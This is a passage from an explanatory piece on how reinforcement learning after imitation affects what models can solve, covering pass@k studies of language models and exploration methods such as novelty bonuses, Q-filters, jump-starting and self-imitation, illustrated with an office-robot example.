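Yue and colleagues used *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is on a single attempt, while pass@k with a large k measures how many problems it can solve given many attempts.

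Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in 0.01%. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 51%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. In the run on 2,000 problems, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

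With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach some right answers through wrong reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's lead on GSM8K, although this check covered few problems. The same pattern appeared on coding problems, where answers must pass unit tests that are hard to pass by guessing.

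Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *The Invisible Leash* by tracking individual questions. At the numbers of samples tested, more questions had a verified solution only before reinforcement learning than only after it.

### Causes other than narrow examples

Narrow examples can't explain most of these results, even though the results resemble those of a learner stuck near its mentor. In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to base models without fine-tuning them first. Reinforcement learning itself narrowed the models' range of methods by making those that already worked more likely and leaving less probability for the rest. This resembles what happens to an observer whose exploration rate falls too fast, except that the model's own early successes take the mentor's place.

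Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the trained models' output until it matched the base model's, but the base model still did better at large k. Drawing 32 samples per problem in training instead of eight helped only slightly. A small penalty for departing from the starting model, which might be expected to preserve its range, left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably.

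Some of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from finishing answers within the token limit rather than from finding new methods. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems. Much of the improvement came from finishing within the limit, and the starting models closed most of that gap when they had more tokens. Where they already had enough, the trained models were right more often on problems both could solve, but they rarely solved a problem that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. Even those few problems may have been within the starting model's reach, since a model that finds a working method 5% of the time would still fail all eight attempts 66% of the time.

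Written examples that show new methods can also widen the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that developers had fine-tuned on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It outperformed its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) they plotted. Reinforcement learning did not widen the range in the same comparison.

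### Solving problems the base model could not

Other researchers replied that the training had been too short. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites ProRL (2025) as evidence that, after prolonged reinforcement learning, a model can solve problems that the base model fails even when sampled many times.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B on a family of synthetic tasks, none of which it had ever solved. At first, the model earned a reward for each test its answer passed, which raised its rate of complete solutions to just under 1%. This partial credit was essential because every sample would otherwise have earned zero. The researchers then rewarded only complete solutions. The rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before the model found the key strategy and went on to solve nearly all the tasks. A designer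 who had stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the strategy.

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on a task where they could check every step: rewriting strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, and was rewarded only for the final letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model has to combine rules. For instance, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" into "a" in one step.

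On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps and later began to use valid shortcuts, which became its most common move after about 12,500 updates. A comparison model trained only to copy its own successful attempts improved faster at first but then levelled off. Copying a successful attempt also copies any invalid steps in it, whereas GRPO makes a type of step more likely only if it is more common in successes than in failures.

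The model had no successes in about 33,000 samples, but its average chance of success could still have been one in 11,000. Even so, it probably didn't have to solve a hard problem by luck first. Most of its training problems were short enough to solve one rule at a time, so it could earn rewards and discover shortcuts on those, then reuse the shortcuts on harder problems. Its chance of solving a hard problem rose before it had solved one. By contrast, nothing the office robot learns in the corridor makes it more likely to open the door.

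The same idea worked in the pretrained model Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning taught it to simplify logic circuits in ways the starting version rarely found in 1,024 attempts.

#### A few examples at the edge

Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve, then fine-tuned it on teacher solutions to 20 problems around that limit, as a step towards harder ones. They then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by −0.5 percentage points on average, while their method raised it by 9.8. The models trained with their method solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

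The average of −0.5 conceals large differences between models. These are the pass@256 scores on MATH500, the largest of the three sets:

| Model | Base | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With teacher examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning widened the range of Qwen3-8B but greatly narrowed that of the Llama model, so neither side of the dispute is right about every model. The new method also changed which problems the models were trained on, so the teacher's examples may not account for all of the improvement.

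Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on whether the starting model can produce a complete solution within a feasible number of samples. In tests on three small models, some versions performed every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never combined the steps during training. They improved substantially after a modest number of examples of combined steps. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit from adding a training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With the same computing budget, adding this stage beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks.

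This account also fits the failures. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved the mathematical skills it targeted, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different kind of strategy.

### Examples that show only one method

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a narrow mentor. A study would have to vary the examples while keeping the later reinforcement learning the same to do that.

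Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, come closest. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B arithmetic problems in which symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. In half the problems, the model is given a starting number and a series of operations and has to find the result. In the other half, it is given the operations and the result and has to find the starting number. The model can work forward through the operations or backward from the end. Both methods can solve both kinds of problem, but each is much easier for one kind.

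Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three groups of models on 2,048 examples each. One group saw only forward solutions, another saw only backward ones, and the third saw a random mixture. All then had the same reinforcement learning on longer problems:

| Methods in the examples | Accuracy on short problems after fine-tuning | Accuracy on longer problems after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
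| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The three groups looked equally good before reinforcement learning, but for different reasons. A single-method model solved nearly all the problems that suited its method and about 60% of the others. A mixed model chose its method at random, so it picked the wrong one half the time. Reinforcement learning taught the mixed models which method to use for which problem. The single-method models got better at the method they knew but made essentially no progress on the problems that suited the other method, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge.

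The single-method models therefore settled on a workable policy when a better one existed, as the office robot does. The experiment doesn't show whether the examples suppressed a method the model already had or only failed to teach it one. A small penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model may also have kept the models from reaching the better policy.

#### Varying the routes in larger sets of examples

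In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) found the same effect with more realistic examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the same number of puzzle solutions from either one teacher model or twelve, then trained it by reward on mathematics. The model's pass@1 on MATH-500 was 34.14% with one teacher and 65.08% with twelve.

A larger group of teachers might include better ones, so Zhang and colleagues also took all the solutions from a single teacher and selected sets of equal size, with either varied or similar sequences of reasoning steps. After the same reinforcement learning, models trained on the varied sets scored 3.39 to 6.17 percentage points higher in average pass@8 on ten sets of mathematics problems. The teacher's ability was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the variety of reasoning.

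The gap was larger for OLMo3-7B on a wide range of puzzles with solutions from a shared pool. The model trained on varied solutions solved nearly twice as many puzzles as the model trained on similar ones. It solved 1,133 that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. However, this was a single run for each model, and the researchers built the similar set to be unusually uniform. Their method's relative gains over random selection and other common ways of choosing examples ranged from 1.2% to 10.8%.

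Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied examples help because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G samples is mixed is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

A model that always solves the same half of its problems and a model that solves every problem half the time both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first produces no mixed groups, while 99% of the second's groups of eight are mixed. On 64 mathematics problems, OLMo3-7B produced mixed groups on 54.7% after fine-tuning on varied examples, 46.9% after similar ones and 51.6% before fine-tuning. It therefore had less to learn from after similar examples than before fine-tuning, but the differences amount to only two to five problems.

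A high score after fine-tuning can therefore be misleading. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating a smaller set of examples raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.75% compared with using more varied examples once, but the models then gained less from reinforcement learning.

Skipping the training on examples would avoid this kind of narrowing. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Applied after fine-tuning on examples, it mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. But fine-tuning may already have raised pass@32, leaving less for reinforcement learning to add. Thirty-two samples may also be too few to reveal the losses that Yue and colleagues found at larger k.

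#### Habits matter more than right answers

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, varied the quality of the examples as well as their content. Their task was Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started at a similar level, but after the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%. Qwen already tended to check its results and to backtrack when an approach failed, and Llama rarely did either. When Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, it matched Qwen. Llama had therefore done worse at first because it hadn't learned to try these habits, but no narrow mentor had caused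 that gap.

Examples that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. A demonstrator that fails can therefore be a good starting point if it shows the moves a better policy needs, like the guide that enters the office room and turns back.

Gandhi and colleagues also used control examples whose reasoning was empty or placeholder text. These left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't help. They harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the habits it had developed when trained without examples.

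## What helps an observer do better than its mentor?

The right remedy depends on what is limiting the learner. More varied examples helped language models that had seen only one method. Such examples would do little for a learner that stops exploring too early, or for one that already knows of a better action but loses reward for departing from its mentor.

### Exploring more

The simplest remedy for too little exploration is to lower the exploration rate in each square according to how often the observer has visited that square, instead of how many trips it has made. In the two-prize example, this raised the observer's chance of finding the larger prize within 1,000 trips from 15% to 43%, without adding random choices at the start. But the observer then has to keep a count for every state. A robot that sees through a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so its designer has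 to decide which states are similar enough to count together.

A designer can also give untried moves a starting value above zero. In the two-prize example, the effect depends on how that value compares with the mentor's prize of 1:

| Starting value of an untried move | Random actions needed to find the larger prize | Found within 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two on the same trip | 15% |
| 0.95 | One, to reach square B | 96% |
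| 1.1 | None | Almost 100% |

Giving a nearby untried move a starting value slightly above that of the mentor's route is enough to make it look better than following the mentor. The observer has already learned what the mentor's route is worth, so the designer doesn't need to know the size of the larger prize. Untried moves further from the start need a higher starting value, because discounting reduces it over more steps.

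High starting values make the search longer, because untried dead ends look just as promising as the door. These values are also hard to maintain in a neural network, where training on the corridor can lower the door's value before the robot has tried it.

A *novelty bonus* makes unfamiliar actions more attractive throughout training. Suppose the office robot adds c/√(n + 1) to its estimate for an action it has tried n times. The corridor's bonus shrinks with every trip, while the untried door keeps its full bonus of c. With c = 10, the robot opens the door after three trips along the corridor. With c = 6, it takes 24 trips. With c = 4, it never opens the door, because the corridor's value without a bonus, 4.78, is already higher than the door's bonus.

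If the exploration bonus counts as reward, backups carry it to earlier squares, and the learner can plan a route to an unfamiliar place instead of reaching it by chance. Price and Boutilier note that their explored and blind regions resemble the known and unknown states in a 1998 algorithm by Kearns and Singh. An observer that kept track of these regions could head for the blind region deliberately.

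Both methods send the learner to places that no one has shown to be safe. A mentor may avoid a staircase because robots fall down it, but a novelty bonus would still draw the learner there. A fall in a simulator only wastes time, but a physical robot may need other limits on where it explores.

#### Weighing what a trial could reveal

A count-based bonus doesn't measure what the learner could gain. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre) instead estimates the *value of information*, the expected improvement in future decisions from what the learner finds out by exploring.

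Suppose the office robot thinks there is a probability p that the room leads straight to the dock, and that otherwise it would have to turn back. Opening the door gains 4.22 per trip if the room leads to the dock and loses 0.91 once if it doesn't. If the robot has N trips left and counts them all equally, the door is worth trying when

p × N × 4.22 > (1 − p) × 0.91

With one trip left, p must be above 18%. The threshold falls to about 2% with ten trips and about 0.2% with 100, so a robot that will make many trips should check even an unlikely alternative.

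The robot can update p, its probability that the door is quicker, by watching the mentor. Suppose p starts at 20%, and the robot believes that the mentor knows the floor, wants to reach the dock and would be 90% likely to choose the door as its usual route if it were quicker. When the robot learns that the mentor always takes the corridor, it should lower p to about 2.4%. It should then leave the door shut if it has only one trip left, but still open it if it has 100.

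This calculation fits Price and Boutilier's suggestion that the exploration rate should depend partly on the observer's belief that the mentor's policy is good enough. They don't give a formula, but here that belief is 1 − p. An observer might reasonably have less confidence in a mentor that pursues a different goal or has different abilities.

In the Bayesian version of implicit imitation from Price's thesis, observing a mentor can affect which actions the observer judges worth testing. Price and Boutilier (2003) also present a Bayesian model in *A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning*, and report that it explores more effectively than their original method when the observer can see every state.

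This approach requires more computation. Price and Boutilier explain that no simple formula gives the probability distribution of a state's value when an observer has little data, which is partly why their original algorithm used a cruder confidence test. The result also depends on the prior. If the robot begins with p at one in a million, it won't open the door even with 100,000 trips left.

### Learning from more than one route

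An observer that watches several mentors can combine parts of their routes. Price and Boutilier extend the augmented backup as follows:

V(s) = R(s) + γ max { maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), maxₘ Σ pₘ(s′ | s) V(s′) }

The second inner maximum picks the mentor whose move leads to the highest expected value from that state, so the observer can use one mentor at one square and another at the next.

Suppose one office mentor goes from the start into the room and stops there, while another starts in the room and goes to the dock. Neither makes the whole trip, but the observer can combine their moves. It uses the second mentor's move to value the room at 10, then the first mentor's move to value the start at 9.0. It can therefore work out that the door is the better route without having tried it.

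Price and Boutilier tested a similar arrangement in a maze. The observer had to reach a goal, but neither of its two mentors started where it did. One mentor travelled to the goal, and the other travelled between two different places. The observer had to combine parts of their routes with its own exploration. Averaged over ten runs, it learned much more quickly than an agent without mentors.

Choosing the mentor with the highest estimate can cause the observer to discard useful information. Suppose mentor A's move has an estimated value of 5 with a lower bound of 1, and mentor B's has an estimated value of 4 with a lower bound of 3. The observer's own best action has a lower bound of 2. The observer picks A, finds that A fails the confidence test, and falls back on its own estimate, although B would have passed. Price and Boutilier acknowledge this problem and suggest considering confidence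 when comparing mentors. They say that for simplicity they studied several mentors without the confidence test, but they also describe the observer in the experiment as using it, so it isn't clear which version produced the result.

More mentors help only if some of them show the observer something useful that the others don't. If one mentor in ten uses the door, ten mentors chosen independently have a 65% chance of including at least one that does. If all ten learned their route from the same colleague, the chance is still 10%. The language models that learned from twelve teachers also did better after reinforcement learning than those that learned from one, but twelve teachers would not have taught a skill that all of them lacked.

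#### Starting away from the mentor's path

A designer who can't find a better mentor may be able to start the observer somewhere the mentor doesn't go. In the two-prize example, an observer that starts at B needs only one random action to find the larger prize. Its chance of finding that prize within 1,000 trips rises from 15% to 38% if one trip in ten starts at B, and to 82% if half do.

Starting the learner from different positions is easy in a simulator that can load any state. With a physical robot, someone may have to carry it to each new position, and some states, such as halfway through a fall, are difficult or dangerous to recreate. The designer also has to choose the starting positions. Picking them at random avoids that choice, but in a large environment most of them will be far from a better route.

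### Loosening the pull towards the mentor

A fixed imitation term biases the learner however much it explores, but a weaker term biases it less. One remedy is therefore to gradually reduce the term's weight during training.

#### Fading the imitation term

Pshikhachev, Egorov and Ivanov (2022), in *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations*, found that steadily fading the reward for resembling the demonstrator doesn't always help. Compared with a fixed reward, fading raised the average score from 325 to 374 in Walker, a simulated walking robot, but lowered it from 19 to 2 in Cartpole, where the learner has to swing a pole upright and balance it.

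The researchers also used a task called Chain, set on a 40-by-40 grid. At each step the learner moves down and either left or right. Moving right incurs a penalty, but a learner that always moves right reaches a corner with a large reward and finishes with a total reward of 100. The researchers mixed one demonstration of this route with up to 99 adversarial ones in which the demonstrator always moved left.

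Jing and colleagues' method, which gradually loosens its limit on departing from the demonstrations, solved the easier versions consistently but the two hardest only occasionally. Pshikhachev and colleagues suggest that the learner may learn to go left under the early limit, and that this habit can persist because the learner has too little experience of going right. Loosening the limit removes the penalty for trying something else but doesn't provide that experience.

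If the term fades too early, the learner may lose a useful starting policy before it can improve on it. To address this, Yang, Yu and colleagues, in *Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations*, penalise the learner for departing from a guide policy, reduce the penalty over time, and improve the guide as well. The guide starts by copying the demonstrations but gradually learns more from the learner's own moves, so it doesn't keep pulling the learner back towards the demonstrator's behaviour.

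Yang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that earned a reward only after moving a set distance. A learner without demonstrations failed on every task. A learner with a fixed guide, and a gradually fading penalty for departing from it, did better than most of the other methods, but the learner with a changing guide did better still. The designer still has to choose how quickly the penalty fades and how quickly the guide gives more weight to the learner.

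#### Imitating only where the mentor's action looks better

A *Q-filter* can switch imitation off in one state and leave it on in another. It applies the imitation term only if the learner's estimate for the mentor's action is higher than its estimate for the action its own policy would choose:

loss = average of (own action − mentor's action)², counting only states where Q(s, mentor's action) > Q(s, own action)

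Q(s, a) is the estimated action value. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, point out that small errors in these estimates can switch imitation on or off. They therefore train several networks to estimate each value and use the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. In one version, the strength of imitation is the probability that the mentor's action is better:

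weight = Φ( (mentor's average estimate − own average estimate) / √(σₘ² + σ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σₘ and σ are the standard deviations of the two sets of estimates. If the estimates average 5 for the mentor's action and 4 for the learner's, and both standard deviations are 1, the weight is 0.76. If both standard deviations are 5, the weight falls to 0.56. A second version bases the weight on how much better the mentor's action seems, and sets the weight to zero if the action seems no better.

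Zhu and colleagues tested the approach on eight robotics tasks. In block stacking, it reached a success rate of 0.920, while an existing method reached 0.064 with the same number of steps. The extra networks add computation, but they also produce the value estimates used in ordinary training, and the researchers report that total computation is similar to that of standard methods.

Neither kind of filter evaluates an action that both the mentor and the learner ignore. If the office robot already copies its mentor at the start, the filter compares going north with itself and never evaluates the door. Once the robot has tried the door and learned that it is worth 9.0, the filter becomes useful by stopping the imitation term from pulling the robot back to the corridor.

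Comparisons are also unreliable in states the learner has never visited. Pshikhachev and colleagues warn that, in their own method, the learner's estimates can rise without limit for demonstrated states it doesn't reach. A similar error in a Q-filter would make the mentor look better than it is, so the learner would keep imitating it. Training several networks may not reveal the error, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

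#### Handing over control step by step

Jump-starting avoids an imitation penalty because the guide policy makes only the first moves of each episode. Once the learner does well enough from the point where it takes over, it starts taking over a little earlier, and this repeats until it controls the whole episode.

If the combination lock has 20 choices, a learner that guesses needs about a million attempts on average to open it once. Now suppose a perfect guide makes the first 19 choices, and the learner takes over one choice earlier each time it succeeds. If it repeats whatever has worked before, each new choice takes two attempts on average, so it learns the whole sequence in about 40. With a guide that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, it needs about 130. With a guide that guesses, it needs about two million, so jump-starting then roughly doubles the number of attempts.

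The guide may still influence the learner after the learner takes over. After following a corridor guide, the office robot would have no experience of the room when it first chose its own move, and its exploration rate might be low by then. Raising the rate again at each handover, or tying it to visit counts, would give the robot a better chance of opening the door.

Jump-starting also needs a guide that can act during training, which a recording can't do by itself. *ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) gets around this for a robot with a single recorded demonstration. Early in training, the robot finds the part of the recording that best matches its current observation and repeats the recorded actions. It stores its successful attempts, and its own policy then takes over. An imitation term keeps the policy close to those attempts at first and fades over time.

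A physical robot arm trained for less than an hour on each of three tasks. When the target's position varied, the arm succeeded in 80.0% of attempts, compared with 40.0% for a policy that cloned the demonstration and 45.0% for a version that didn't look up matching parts of the recording. A version that cloned the stored successes without further reinforcement learning reached 68.3%, and its difference from 80.0% could be due to chance (p = 0.144).

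The arm became more reliable than a clone, but its reward measured how closely its recent camera images matched the demonstration, so training gave it little incentive to find a different way of doing the task. In the office, such a reward would favour the corridor even after the robot had found the door.

#### Learning from its own best runs

A learner can also replace its mentor's examples with its own successes. In *self-imitation*, it stores its past moves and copies only those that led to a higher return than it expected. The strength of each update is

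max(return received − V(s), 0)

Pshikhachev and colleagues add the mentor's demonstrations to the same store. On the office floor, a corridor demonstration has a return of 4.78 at the start. It affects learning strongly while the robot values the start at zero, and less when that value reaches 4. It has no effect once the robot has found the door and values the start at 9.0, so the designer doesn't have to choose a schedule for fading it out.

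In Chain, this method performed consistently however many adversarial demonstrations the researchers added. They also tested it on four simulated control tasks with rare rewards, using 25 mediocre demonstrations for each. These are average scores over five runs:

| Method | Cheetah | Walker | Hopper | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 11 | 288 | 0.4 | 63 |
| Self-imitation without demonstrations | 0 | 71 | 0.04 | 0 |
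| Limit on departing from the demonstrations, loosened over time | 214 | 481 | 18 | 0 |
| Self-imitation with demonstrations | 393 | 502 | 36 | 674 |

At first, almost all the moves the learner copied came from the demonstrations. The demonstrations' share fell quickly as the learner began to outperform the demonstrator, and then stayed at zero. Reducing the number of demonstrations from 25 to one made little difference to the final score, except in Hopper.

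Self-imitation can overvalue an action that sometimes gives a high reward by luck. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 6. The first action averages only 5, but updates that ignore lower-than-expected results push its estimated value towards 10. The method alternates these updates with ordinary ones, which partly corrects the error.

A learner that uses self-imitation can ignore useful demonstrations that don't end in a reward. Pshikhachev and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to stack three cubes. A demonstration that stacks only two earns no reward, so the learner treats it as useless, even though it shows most of the task. They suggest that self-imitation could reduce this problem if it also credited moves that lead to valuable states.

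The results in Chain depended on the one demonstration that moved right. If all 100 had moved left, the learner would have had no good example to pick out and would have needed to find the reward alone. The office robot has no good example either. Until it opens the door, its own best runs all follow the corridor, and copying them makes it more likely to take the corridor again.
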